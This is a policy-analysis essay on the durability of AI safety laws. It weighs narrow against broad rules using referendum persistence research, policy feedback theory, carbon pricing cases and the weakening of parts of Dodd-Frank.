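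Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. At 100 years, just under 80% of narrowly approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of narrowly rejected ones. Many rejected policies passed in the first few years or decades after their defeat, but the gap narrowed more slowly after that.

The pattern was similar across policy topics and political leanings. Removing policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, so trivial or forgotten laws do not explain it. Freitas-Groff also looked at acts of Congress and referendums abroad, with smaller samples and shorter records. Stanford IRISS's profile of his research, *Zach Freitas-Groff*, reports that the result extended to these cases.

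His explanation is that a policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and afterwards most people stop thinking about it, whether it won or lost. He found no evidence that policies created their own support over time, which counts against the theory that broad laws build a constituency.

The finding closest to the question of breadth comes from Freitas-Groff's reply to a reader who asked whether ambitious measures fared differently. He had rated each measure's impact on a five-point scale and collected official forecasts of its effect on public finances, but neither predicted how persistent the policy was. Measures that would directly affect more people did persist less, as did measures that had received more news coverage before the election cycle.

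This finding favours narrow rules on one measure, coverage, and suggests that the size of a policy's effects does not matter much. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because he reported only the direction of the association, which could be slight. The people a policy affects also include those it benefits, so a rule that protects millions could count as broad even if it places duties on only five companies.

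A more basic problem is that the study measures persistence as a gap between how often passed and failed policies are in force later. Suppose that, after some decades, 80% of narrowly approved measures and 40% of narrowly rejected ones are in force, a gap of 40 points. The gap could shrink to 30 because voters repealed more of the approved measures, leaving 70% in force. It could also shrink to 30 with no extra repeals, because more of the rejected measures eventually passed, bringing their share to 50%. Only the first case would mean that policies affecting many people are fragile. The second would mean that such policies tend to pass sooner or later, which is nearly the opposite of what people who favour narrow rules have in mind. Freitas-Groff cautioned that his predictors concern how much a decision matters decades later, not how hard a policy is to repeal.

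Measures that affect many people probably attract more news coverage, so the two findings may both reflect the effect of attention. They would then give different predictions for frontier AI laws, which bind few companies but receive a great deal of coverage.

Freitas-Groff found signs that policies persist less when they can be adjusted up or down. Proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and he found something similar for taxes. SB 1047 followed the same course, though without a referendum, and returned in a weaker form as SB 53. Legislators can easily adjust duties on AI developers by raising a threshold or dropping an audit, so his main estimate may overstate how lasting the effect of a single vote on them would be.

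### Why narrow laws might only seem to last

Legislators choose how broad to make a law, often while thinking about who will attack it later. This creates a selection problem. Because breadth isn't assigned at random, it can appear to help or hurt a law's chances of lasting even when it has no effect.

Suppose that laws have a 2% chance of ending each year in states where politicians like regulation and an 8% chance in states where they don't, whatever the laws contain. If broad bills pass only in the friendly states and narrow ones only in the hostile states, about 82% of the broad laws and 43% of the narrow ones will survive ten years. A researcher who ignored the difference between the states would wrongly conclude that breadth protects a law. Broad laws could also look less durable than they are, because a party that briefly controls the government might pass its broadest bills just before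 losing power, and those laws would face a hostile majority soon after.

Close referendums do not remove this problem, because chance determines whether a measure at 50.1% becomes law but not how many people it affects. Measures that affect many people may also differ from others in subject, wording and the wealth of their opponents. A cleaner test would compare broad and narrow versions of the same rule, with chance determining which version became law. Bills where an amendment to broaden the rule passed or failed by a vote or two would come close. None of the studies described here makes such a comparison.

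Narrow laws might also last because they do little. If a law burdens nobody much, its opponents have no reason to spend time repealing it, and it can stay on the books for decades without improving anyone's safety. Freitas-Groff's result on impact is some evidence against this as a general explanation of why policies last. Lowande and Poznansky also found that the orders in their more durable group tended to be more significant than the rest, using another team's ratings of 3,512 orders. But each measure in the referendum study had mattered enough to somebody to reach a ballot. State legislatures pass many bills that nobody would care enough about to put on a ballot, and a narrow AI law could be one of them.

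The older evidence also concerns different kinds of rule. A spending programme can end when Congress stops funding it, and people who lose a payment notice at once. The 4.5% rate could be too low for safety rules, because companies pay to comply with them and the people they protect may never know that a rule prevented an accident. It could also be too high, because safety rules cost the government little to keep, and a rule with no budget does not come up for yearly funding decisions. These rates are also for federal laws, while most American AI laws are state laws, and Colorado passed its replacement law in two weeks.

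AI adds the risk that a law stays in force after it has stopped being useful. Freitas-Groff suggests that policies last so long that changes in technology may end their usefulness before politics does. For example, a computing threshold might no longer identify the most dangerous models. Legislators would then have to change the law to preserve its purpose, and a study that treated every change as a loss would wrongly include this one.

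### How much a clean first year shows

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, and no legislature has repealed one. Suppose each had stood for a full year without repeal or alteration, which overstates how long the two newer laws have lasted. At an annual hazard of 4.5%, the chance of all three lasting the year unchanged is 0.955³, or about 87%. At 9%, it is 75%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would then put the chance of the lower one at about 54%.

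Even a very high rate of repeal or alteration would be hard to rule out. If each of these three laws had a 63% chance of being repealed or altered every year, all three would still last their first year unchanged about one time in twenty.

The replacement of Colorado's 2024 law is more informative than a year without changes, because changes are rarer. A law with a 4.5% chance of being changed each year has about a 9% chance of being changed within two years, and a law with a 9% annual chance has about a 17% chance. The replacement therefore nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one. But people discuss Colorado because its law failed. A fair count would include every broad AI law that states passed in 2024, even those that have not been changed.

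The three frontier laws are also not independent of one another, because they are similar, the same companies have reason to oppose them, and a single act of Congress could displace all three. Even if they were independent, with a 9% annual hazard the chance of seeing no change would fall to one in twenty only after 32 law-years (a law-year is one law in force for one year), or almost eleven years for three laws. At the ordinary rate of 4.5%, that would take 66 law-years, or 22 years.

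## How a law creates supporters and opponents

Three frontier AI laws would need almost eleven years to build up an informative record of survival. Until then, we can examine the arguments for narrow and broad rules, which both rely on policy feedback, a law's effect on its own later politics. Advocates of narrow rules expect them to create fewer opponents, while advocates of broad rules expect them to create more supporters. Both could be right, in which case it matters which effect is larger.

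### How a law builds its own support

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, reviewed the early research on policy feedback and described several ways a policy can change later politics. The simplest is that people who receive something from a law have a reason to defend it. They often organise only after the law exists. American Civil War veterans, for example, became an effective lobby after Congress made their pensions more generous, and then demanded further increases.

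People often don't organise to win a shared benefit, because each of them gains from a successful campaign whether or not they join it. Groups can overcome this with a selective incentive, a benefit that goes only to members. AARP, the lobby for older Americans, attracted members by selling them health insurance, which at first made up for poor public provision and later filled the gaps left by Medicare.

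A law can also become hard to reverse because people have made commitments that depend on it. Pierson borrowed this idea from economic historians, who had noticed that a technology can persist after better ones appear. This tends to happen when the technology is expensive to set up, when people get better at using it, when each user gains from doing what the others do, and when everyone expects it to stay. Social Security, the US public pension, is similarly hard to replace because today's workers pay for today's pensioners. A switch to private savings would make one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. President Reagan could not restructure the system, but Britain's earnings-related pension was less mature, and Margaret Thatcher's government moved a large part of provision to the private sector.

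Finally, a law can weaken its opponents. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik followed American reforms in six areas, including taxes, farm subsidies and air travel. He argues that lasting reforms break up the institutions and interests that supported the old policy. Airline deregulation is the clearest example. Kelman recounts in *How to sustain reforms* that it eliminated the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had championed the old system, and drove the carriers that had gained most from regulation into bankruptcy. New airlines appeared and invested in new routes. Kelman had also helped to lead the 1990s reforms of government purchasing. These worked well by most accounts but left the old interest groups in place, and Patashnik was less sure that they would last.

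How a law creates supporters and opponents does not depend directly on its breadth. Airline deregulation concerned one industry and Social Security concerns almost every worker, but both became hard to undo because people had rearranged their businesses or lives around them.

Feedback may also be less common than these examples suggest. Pierson wrote that nobody knew how often it occurred. Twenty years later, Patashnik and Zelizer repeated a colleague's complaint in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that researchers kept choosing cases where feedback had appeared. Jacobs and Mettler, who studied public opinion on the Affordable Care Act, also argue in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* that feedback does not always occur and that other forces can offset it. This fits the referendum research, in which Freitas-Groff found no sign that policies built up their own support.

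### How a law turns people against it

Self-undermining feedback strengthens a law's opponents or weakens its supporters. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver describe three ways it can arise.

An organised group may discover losses it did not foresee. European support for biofuels began with a coalition of farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups. As the effects on land use and food prices became clearer, part of the coalition turned against the policy, and the European Union reduced its support but did not end it.

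Politicians can also exploit voters' dislike of losses. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare and charged richer pensioners up to $800 extra a year to help pay for it. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would owe the full $800. Support collapsed even among the poorer pensioners who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. The law had passed overwhelmingly, so a wide margin at passage does not reliably protect a law from repeal.

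The third route is that more alternatives become available. A legislature that dislikes its own law can drop it more easily once another government has tried something else. For example, a state with a more demanding frontier AI law than California's SB 53 could copy SB 53 as a less demanding replacement.

Patashnik's book *Countermobilization* (2023) examines the more dramatic cases, in which a policy provokes an organised backlash by imposing losses, overreaching or challenging arrangements that people value. According to SoRelle's 2025 review of the same title, Patashnik thinks a sustained backlash needs a motive, the means to organise and an opportunity to fight. The motive comes mainly from the law's design. Opponents in the United States usually have the opportunity, because those who lose in the legislature can try a court, an agency or another level of government. Patashnik collected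 episodes from New York Times coverage between 1960 and 2019 and also studied policies that caused no backlash, such as the savings and loan bailout, so his evidence is not limited to cases where a backlash occurred.

SoRelle objects that his definition of backlash includes much ordinary interest-group politics, and would limit the word to reactions against a loss of status. One of her examples is the North Carolina campaign against legal protections for transgender people, which placed no direct burden on those who opposed them. The argument about breadth therefore can't rely only on counting the people a rule burdens, since that count can miss some of the rule's strongest opponents.

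### The argument from fewer enemies

The case for narrow rules is that they burden fewer groups, so fewer groups organise against them, and as a result fewer people press for their repeal.

The first step is true of direct costs if a narrow rule means one that covers few companies. But companies outside a rule may expect it to reach them later, or to raise the price or limit the supply of something they use. Leicht noted that SB 1047's most vocal critics included academics who favour open-source software and companies other than the leading AI developers. The bill would have placed few or no duties on most of them.

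The second step is weaker, because small groups with a lot at stake organise easily. Suppose a rule costs companies $100 million a year. If five developers bear the cost equally, each pays $20 million, and any one of them could sensibly spend $1 million on lobbying by itself. If 50,000 employers bear it, each pays $2,000, and none of them would fund a campaign alone. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik warned that policies are likely to run into trouble when their benefits are diffuse but they impose large short-term losses on particular groups. A law that placed heavy duties on a few AI developers to protect everyone would match his description.

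But the 50,000 employers may already have an association that lobbies for them, in which case organising takes little effort. A broad rule can even help to create one. Pierson quotes the political scientist David Vogel on the American regulatory laws of the early 1970s, many of which applied across industries. Executives who had thought of themselves as steelmakers or grocers became more aware of their common interests, and formed or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. This is the best evidence in the feedback literature that broad rules create more opponents.

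It also shows the weakness of the third step. Businesses organised in opposition, yet the main environmental laws of that period are still in force, and Patashnik and Zelizer list the Clean Air Act among the reforms that became self-sustaining. The new lobbies may have done more damage to later proposals than to the laws that prompted them. If so, a broad rule could last and still make the next rule harder to pass.

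Opponents who cannot repeal a law can still weaken it. Patashnik cites Leah Stokes's research on environmental policy, which found that interest groups often did this through lawsuits and lobbying after a law was enacted. These methods depend more on money and persistence than on the number of opponents, so a rule with five rich opponents is not obviously safer than one with thousands of poorer ones.

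The argument is stronger for light duties than for covering few companies. Lowering the cost per company gives each one less reason to fight a rule, whether the rule covers five companies or 50,000. SB 53 imposes light duties and covers few companies, so its survival so far cannot show which feature matters.

### The argument from more friends

The case for broad rules is that a broad rule benefits more people, those people notice the benefit, and they or their representatives punish politicians who try to take it away.

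Patashnik gives some support to the overall conclusion. He thinks larger programmes tend to outlast tiny ones because a programme needs a coalition that includes working people, who are more likely to vote and take part in civic life. He also credits Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, with helping to save the Affordable Care Act. Its beneficiaries are relatively poor, but governors, hospitals and insurers also depend on it.

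But adding beneficiaries can weaken a programme. In the 1960s, planners of the Model Cities programme wanted to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. Members of Congress each wanted something for their own voters, and by the time the bill passed, 227 congressional districts were eligible to share the same total amount. Patashnik and Zelizer report that the money was spread so thinly that no constituency cared much about keeping it. The government merged the programme into another funding stream a few years later.

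The people who benefit from a rule against a widespread harm usually gain only a little each, so few of them organise. Patashnik and Zelizer find that when such policies last, it is typically because institutions have changed in their favour or because the policy pays somebody to provide a service. The provider then has a large stake in keeping the policy. A broad rule with no such provider could protect millions of people and have almost no active defenders.

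### Pollution prices and energy subsidies

Environmental policy is a useful test because governments have used similar tools with very different results. The table lists what people believed they lost or gained, which sometimes differs from what economists would calculate.

| Policy | Visible costs | Visible gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US acid rain trading, 1990 | Power companies paid for monitors and cleaner operation | Power companies received tradable allowances | The statute survives, but the market collapsed |
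| Australia's carbon price, 2012 | A few hundred businesses paid directly, and electricity bills rose | Households received tax cuts and higher benefits | Parliament repealed it in 2014 |
| Canada's consumer carbon charge, 2019 | Drivers and households paid more for fuel | Households received regular rebates | The government ended it in April 2025 |
| Canada's industrial carbon price, 2019 | Large facilities paid for emissions above a benchmark | Cleaner facilities earned credits they could sell | It outlasted the consumer charge |
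| US clean energy credits, 2022 | Few people paid an identifiable charge | Manufacturers, power companies, car buyers and homeowners received credits | Congress ended or shortened many of them in 2025 |

The acid rain programme was narrow in both its coverage and the harms it addressed, since it dealt with sulphur dioxide from power stations. *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (2012) identifies it as the world's first large-scale use of cap-and-trade against pollution. Under cap-and-trade, a government limits total emissions and issues allowances that add up to the limit. A company must hold one allowance for each ton it emits and can sell or save any it does not need.

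For each ton a company emitted beyond its allowances, it automatically paid $2,000 and forfeited an allowance, and a continuous monitor cost almost $1 million per smokestack. But Congress also gave the industry something to protect. In *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, Joskow and Schmalensee describe the allowances as valuable permits that the law gave to electric utilities, and find clear signs that interest groups competed for them. In the programme's first phase, from 1995 to 1999, emissions fell about 30% below the cap as companies saved allowances for the stricter limits due in 2000. The saved allowances would have been worthless if Congress had ended the programme.

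Luck also contributed to the programme's success. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, judge that the programme performed well but trace a substantial part of its low cost to earlier railway deregulation, which made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal. The allowances did not protect the market for ever. After a federal court rejected a related pollution rule in 2008, the Environmental Protection Agency wrote a replacement that did not accept the old allowances, which sold for less than a dollar each at the government's 2012 auction. A count of repeals would not include this change, because Congress had not repealed anything.

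Australia's carbon price shows that a rule can meet wide opposition even if it binds few companies. Only a few hundred businesses had to pay it, but the Treasury expected it to raise household electricity prices by about 10%, and Tony Abbott won the 2013 election after promising to abolish it. Its supporters had tried to win households over by compensating them with tax cuts and higher pensions. Such benefits protect a rule only if they are hard to separate from it. Abbott's government kept most of the compensation when it repealed the price, so households had little to lose from repeal.

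Canada provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because one 2018 act created both a consumer carbon charge and an industrial carbon price. The consumer charge affected far more people and also had far more beneficiaries. The government returned about 90% of the money to households, and its budget watchdog calculated that most of them received more in rebates than they paid in the charge. Mark Carney, whose Liberal Party had introduced the charge, still cut it to zero within weeks of becoming prime minister. He kept the industrial price, although Alberta then weakened its own version by freezing the rate at C$95 a tonne.

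This is evidence for narrow coverage and against the idea that more beneficiaries mean more defenders. But the two prices differed in other ways. Drivers paid the consumer charge every time they filled up. A factory paid only for emissions above a benchmark for its output, and a factory below the benchmark could earn credits. The industrial price may have survived mainly because it was cheap and gave some companies an asset, rather than because it covered few emitters.

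The Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that created or extended American energy tax credits, is the hardest case for feedback theory. It imposed few visible losses, and companies had announced factories in many Republican districts. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leader not to repeal the credits wholesale. Most of those still in Congress voted the next summer for a budget law that repealed many of them. That law ended the credit for buying an electric car in September 2025 and credits for home improvements at the end of the year, and it set early deadlines for new wind and solar projects. Credits for nuclear power, energy storage and carbon capture lasted longer, but with new restrictions.

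Car buyers and homeowners were the most numerous beneficiaries, and their credits ended first. People who had already bought a car lost nothing, and potential buyers did not form a lobby. Nuclear and storage companies had more at stake per company and did better, though Republicans also liked some of these technologies more than others. Politics explains much of the rest, since Democrats had passed the act without a Republican vote and a new majority wanted money for tax cuts. Most of the investments meant to make the law irreversible were also less than three years old.

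In these five cases, the number of people who noticed a policy's cost predicted its survival somewhat better than the number who benefited, which was a poor predictor. Having an asset that depended on the rule also seems to have helped a policy survive. But five other policies could show a different pattern, and these five all raise or spend money, which most AI safety rules do not.

### Who would defend an AI safety rule

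When a rule prevents an AI catastrophe, nobody can identify the people it saved. Patashnik similarly observes that public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease may do a great deal of good but attract few defenders. An AI rule would therefore probably depend for support on people who benefit from it more directly.

Auditors are the most likely supporters, because they would be providers of the kind that Patashnik and Zelizer describe. The audit requirement in Illinois would bring them income, while SB 53 creates no equivalent group. But audit firms have an interest in keeping the requirement, and they may not mind if the audits become easy to pass.

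Insurers could benefit from incident reports that help them set prices, and they might want safety standards that reduce claims. But they can protect themselves more cheaply by excluding AI losses from their policies. Until they sell a lot of cover for such losses, they have little reason to spend money defending a safety law.

Developers that already comply with a law may be more likely to support it. A company that has hired a safety team and built a reporting system has paid much of the cost of complying, and it may want its competitors to face the same duties. Light duties create less of this support, since a company could abandon a safety framework it designed for SB 53 without losing much. Heavier duties would give companies more reason to oppose a bill, but those that complied after it passed would have more invested in keeping it. Legislators who lighten a bill to get it passed may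 therefore reduce companies' later support for the law.

Few employees become whistleblowers, and most do not expect to. Whistleblower protection could still matter politically if an employee used it to reveal something alarming, because the public would see an example of what the law does.

Parents are numerous and can describe specific harms to their children. They have a strong reason to defend rules on children's chatbots, and victims of fake intimate images have a strong reason to defend the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Neither group gains much directly from a duty to assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Legislators could put both kinds of rule into one law and hope that parents would defend all of it. The fate of the energy credits suggests that a later majority might keep only the popular parts.

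All of this is inferred from older policies. No American frontier AI law has yet faced a serious repeal attempt in its own legislature, so nobody has seen which of these groups would get involved.

### Early costs, late benefits and public opinion

Leicht argued in December 2024 that rules aimed at the dangers of future AI systems immediately give companies paperwork and reporting duties, and strike people as another obstacle to innovation, but are unlikely to make anyone's life noticeably better soon. Leicht called this "a recipe for unpopular policies" and expected the opposition to last, because the critics of SB 1047 now knew one another and knew which arguments worked.

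The older evidence partly supports this. Medicare was running within a year of its passage. Social Security began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay monthly pensions until 1942. By the end of the 1930s it was losing popularity to a rival scheme that paid at once, and Congress moved the first payments up to 1940 and made them more generous. Legislators cannot bring forward the benefit of avoiding a disaster in the same way.

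Gieczewski and Li (2020), in *Dynamic Policy Sabotage*, provide a mathematical model that helps to show when delay is harmful. Voters do not know whether a new policy is good. A good policy produces visible successes at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and a bad one never does. If voters begin with confidence p that the policy is good, and t years pass without a success, their confidence falls to:

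μ = p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

A lack of visible successes reduces voters' confidence in a policy less when they expect successes to be rare. Suppose voters are initially 60% confident that a policy is good. If they expect a good policy to produce a visible success every two years on average (λ = 0.5), four years without one reduces their confidence to about 17%. If they expect one every twenty years (λ = 0.05), their confidence falls only to about 55%.

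So a late benefit hurts a rule most when its supporters have promised an early one. This fits another of Leicht's complaints, that some advocates lost credibility by making AI-assisted pathogens sound more imminent than the evidence then justified. Voters in the model keep a policy only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost to them, so a rule that rarely succeeds must either cost them little or bring a large benefit each time it succeeds. Opponents in the model also sabotage moderately popular policies, because delaying a success can change the election result. They leave alone policies popular enough to survive without a success.

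Public opinion in 2026 was friendlier to AI regulation than one might expect from Leicht's argument. The polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms, while groups that favoured safety rules did well.

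These results count against the prediction that safety rules would be broadly unpopular, at least so far. They are weaker evidence about whether the rules will last, because the poll questions covered AI in general, not a particular duty or its cost. Transformer also judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A legislator could therefore weaken a reporting duty without much risk of losing a seat, while a developer that wanted the change would be watching closely.

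Worry about AI could also fade. Patashnik and Zelizer pointed out that opponents of Dodd-Frank, the financial law that followed the 2008 crash, would find it easier to call the law unnecessary once the crisis had faded from memory. An AI rule that works could face the same argument after ten years without a major incident, and its supporters could not easily prove that the rule was the reason.

Patashnik would not put much weight on polls taken when a law passes, since many people have no settled view until they have lived with it. He makes a partial exception for well-known provisions. From the start, Americans liked the Affordable Care Act's protection for people with existing illnesses and disliked its penalty for going uninsured, and only the protection lasted. Polling people separately about outside audits or incident reports, and telling them what each would cost, would be a better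 guide to which parts of an AI law are vulnerable.

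## Repeal and dilution in financial regulation

Financial laws help show which parts of a law are vulnerable, because broad financial statutes often contain narrow rules. Rules in the same statute come from the same Congress and later face the same elections and presidents. If one lasts and another doesn't, the difference is more likely to come from the rules themselves than if the two were in separate laws.

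The best example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the 2008 financial crisis. Roberta Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* reports that the act is 848 pages long and required regulators to write 400 rules. Congress has never repealed the act as a whole, but Congress and regulators have weakened many of its parts.

| Part of Dodd-Frank | Breadth | Who paid | Who defended it | What happened |
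|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps push-out rule | One activity, mostly at four banks | Large banks that traded swaps | Some legislators and a senior bank regulator | Congress removed most of it in 2014, before it took effect |
| Limits on bankers' pay | Many financial firms, in open wording | Banks and their highest-paid staff | Regulators, who drafted rules in 2011 and 2016 | Regulators had adopted no rules by 2018 |
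| Strict supervision of large banks | About 38 banks, with many duties | Those banks | Opponents of the 2018 law | Congress raised the automatic threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018 |
| Volcker rule | Most banks, but only certain investments | Mainly banks with large trading businesses | Senators who would not accept full repeal | Congress exempted small banks in 2018, and regulators later loosened the rest |
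| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Most consumer lending | Banks and other lenders | Its staff union, among others | It still exists, after attempts to cut off its money and dismiss most of its staff |

### What happened to the parts of Dodd-Frank

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments for a set period. In a credit default swap, for example, the buyer makes regular payments and the seller pays out if a third party fails to repay a debt. Banks use swaps to reduce risk, but can also gamble with them. The push-out rule required banks to move some of their swap business into separately funded affiliates or lose access to federal support. According to the National Law Review, it exempted swaps tied to interest rates, foreign currencies, gold and silver, so it was narrow in the contracts it covered as well as in the number of banks it affected.

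Four banks accounted for 93% of swap activity, according to *Warren and Cummings Ask Banks about Swaps Trading Practices* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2015). They had lobbied against the Dodd-Frank swaps push-out rule for almost two years (Retirement Income Journal, *Watchdog group decries change in swaps regulation*). In December 2014, their allies in Congress attached an amendment to a $1.1 trillion government funding bill. Citigroup's lobbyists had drafted the amendment's original wording, according to Daniel Warren's *Congress's Rollback of the Dodd-Frank Swaps Push-Out Rule* (2015).

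American Banker's *Battle over Swaps Repeal Continues as TRIA Extension Falters* reported that Senators Warren, a Democrat, and David Vitter, a Republican, tried to remove the amendment. They failed, so lawmakers could save the rule only by voting against funding the government. The bill passed the House by 219 votes to 206 and the Senate by 56 to 40.

Congress kept the swaps push-out rule for swaps based on asset-backed securities, with an exception for managing risk, though people often call the change a repeal. It made the change seven months before the effective date given in Skadden's *Congress Lessens Impact of Swaps Push-Out Rule* (2014). As with Colorado's 2024 AI law, nobody yet depended on the rule.

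The push-out rule is evidence against the idea that covering few companies protects a rule. Each of the four banks had a lot to gain from changing it, and most voters had probably never heard of it. But the rule also had weaknesses unrelated to its breadth. Critics argued that moving swaps to less regulated companies could make a future crisis worse, and Daniel Warren reports that some analysts expected the rule to have little effect either way.

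The wording of the limits on bankers' pay was much more open-ended, and regulators never completed them. Dodd-Frank told six agencies to discourage pay that rewarded dangerous risks but let them decide which employees to cover. According to *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018), banks argued that their own boards should identify the risky employees, and the agencies largely accepted this in their 2011 proposal. They never adopted that proposal, and they circulated a new version in 2016 but shelved it after President Trump took office (Coffee, 2018). The duty could not bind banks until the agencies acted, so Congress did not have to repeal it.

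Patashnik and Zelizer report that by September 2013, regulators had missed 61% of the 280 deadlines for Dodd-Frank rules that had passed. They argue that leaving so much to regulators preserved the industry's power, because banks could keep lobbying over each rule after losing the vote in Congress.

Dodd-Frank's strict supervision of large banks was more detailed, and applied to those with more than $50 billion in assets. They had to hold enough cash or easily sold assets to meet withdrawals, write "living wills" explaining how they could close safely, and show in stress tests that they could survive a severe downturn. By 2018 even prominent regulators thought $50 billion was too low, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)*. Critics argued that regional banks mostly took deposits and made loans, and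 that the fixed costs of compliance weighed more heavily on them.

The 2018 law raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion. For banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, it kept regular stress tests by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and let the Federal Reserve decide which other duties to impose. It exempted banks between $50 billion and $100 billion from almost all the stricter duties. The bill passed the Senate 67 to 31 and the House 258 to 159, with support from both parties.

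This change could look modest because it kept most of the banks' assets under strict supervision. According to Congressional Research Service figures for September 2017, 25 of the 38 banks on its list fell below the new automatic threshold, but the other 13 held about 79% of the group's combined assets. Some of the 25 were American arms of large foreign banks, which were subject to separate tests, so the actual relief was smaller than the count suggests.

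The Volcker rule bars banks from proprietary trading, or trading for their own profit instead of for customers, and limits their investments in hedge funds. Because banks may still trade to serve customers or reduce their own risks, regulators needed a way to tell permitted trades from forbidden ones. Their original rule presumed that a position held for less than 60 days was proprietary.

The House wanted to repeal the Volcker rule in 2018, but the Senate agreed only to exempt most banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Regulators then loosened the rule for the remaining banks. In 2019 they dropped the 60-day presumption and simplified the paperwork, and in 2020 they allowed more kinds of investment funds. The ban remains in the statute, but banks have more room to argue that a trade is allowed.

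The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the broadest of the five parts. It writes and enforces rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. Congress tried to protect it by funding it through the Federal Reserve instead of yearly spending bills. Patashnik and Zelizer thought in 2013 that the bureau could win public trust and gain power over time if it became established. By 2018 Coffee was calling the bureau "a weak and muted agency".

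In 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half, in the budget law that also ended many clean energy credits. The Trump administration also tried to stop the funding altogether, which almost closed the bureau before officials suspended the policy, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*. By late September 2026 three federal judges had ruled against the cutoff, as Berry (2026) reported in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*.

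The administration also planned to dismiss about two-thirds of the bureau's staff. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026) reports that an appeals court blocked the immediate cuts in June. The bureau's employees helped defend it, since their union had brought the case. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*, the court sent the plan back to a lower court for review, which left later cuts possible.

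Congress had created the bureau by statute, which helped protect it by giving judges grounds to stop officials from closing it. But judges can more easily keep an agency open than make its leaders bring cases against lenders. Durability includes enforcement, so the bureau has been less durable than its continued existence suggests.

### Two older laws

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting scandals at several large companies. One section requires an outside auditor to report on a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its accounts accurate. Coffee explains that the statute required auditors only to report on management's own assessment of these controls. In 2004 a new accounting oversight board expanded this into a full audit, which was especially expensive for small companies relative to their size.

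The board later relaxed its standard. Congress exempted the smallest public companies in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and in 2012 it gave many newly listed companies a temporary exemption. Exempting small companies may have protected the duty for large ones, because it removed the opponents with the best complaint. Romano notes that large and small companies had already split over Sarbanes-Oxley, so the large ones might not have joined a campaign for full repeal.

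The Banking Act of 1933, often called the Glass-Steagall Act, introduced two broad policies. It largely separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which help companies sell shares and bonds. It also created federal deposit insurance, which repays customers when a bank fails. The Federal Reserve loosened the separation during the 1980s, and Congress repealed its main provisions in 1999. Deposit insurance, by contrast, is still in force, and its limit has grown from $2,500 per depositor in 1934 to $250,000.

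Both policies applied to much of the banking industry, so coverage does not explain the difference. Deposit insurance gave millions of people protection they would notice losing, and it helped banks attract deposits. Separating commercial from investment banking kept commercial banks out of a profitable business, and its benefit to the public, a lower risk of a crisis, was harder to see. This fits the evidence on policy feedback that people defend a rule more readily when they own something that depends on it.

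Still, the separation lasted 66 years. A law with only a 1% chance of repeal each year has about a 52% chance of lasting that long, so the separation's repeal is weak evidence that it was poorly designed to last.

### Coffee and Romano on laws passed in a crisis

*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) argues that financial rules tend to tighten after a crash and loosen as people stop paying attention, a pattern it calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Coffee's explanation starts from the economist Mancur Olson's observation that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Investors are numerous and scattered, so banks normally have more influence. A crisis makes it worthwhile for ambitious politicians to organise the public, and Congress passes a strict law. When attention fades, regulators hesitate, enforcement weakens and legislators start removing requirements.

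Systemic risk is the danger that one firm's failure will bring down others. Coffee expects rules against it to be especially weak, and he calls its prevention "a political orphan". Pension funds and unions often oppose the financial industry on other issues, but they may side with it here because limits on risky lending can reduce jobs.

This theory fits the history of Dodd-Frank fairly well but explains little about timing. The main financial laws of the 1930s went largely unchanged for about half a century, while Congress began cutting back Dodd-Frank within five years. Coffee suggests that the 1929 crash produced clearer villains and that the public may have liked keeping banks small. These explanations are plausible, but he offered them after seeing how long the laws lasted.

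He also observed in 2018 that Europe had not loosened its rules in the same way, and attributed this to its fragmented politics, in which no single election can change control of the whole system. That protection has limits, as the European Union showed when it decided to delay parts of its AI Act.

Romano worries about nearly the opposite problem. She argues that Congress passes major financial laws when it knows least about what went wrong, so it adopts proposals that advocates already had ready. Some of these will be mistakes, and they are hard to correct because the House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she calls the result a one-way ratchet. In a later presentation, Romano (2024) reported that laws passed after crises differed significantly in their regulatory effects from other financial laws.

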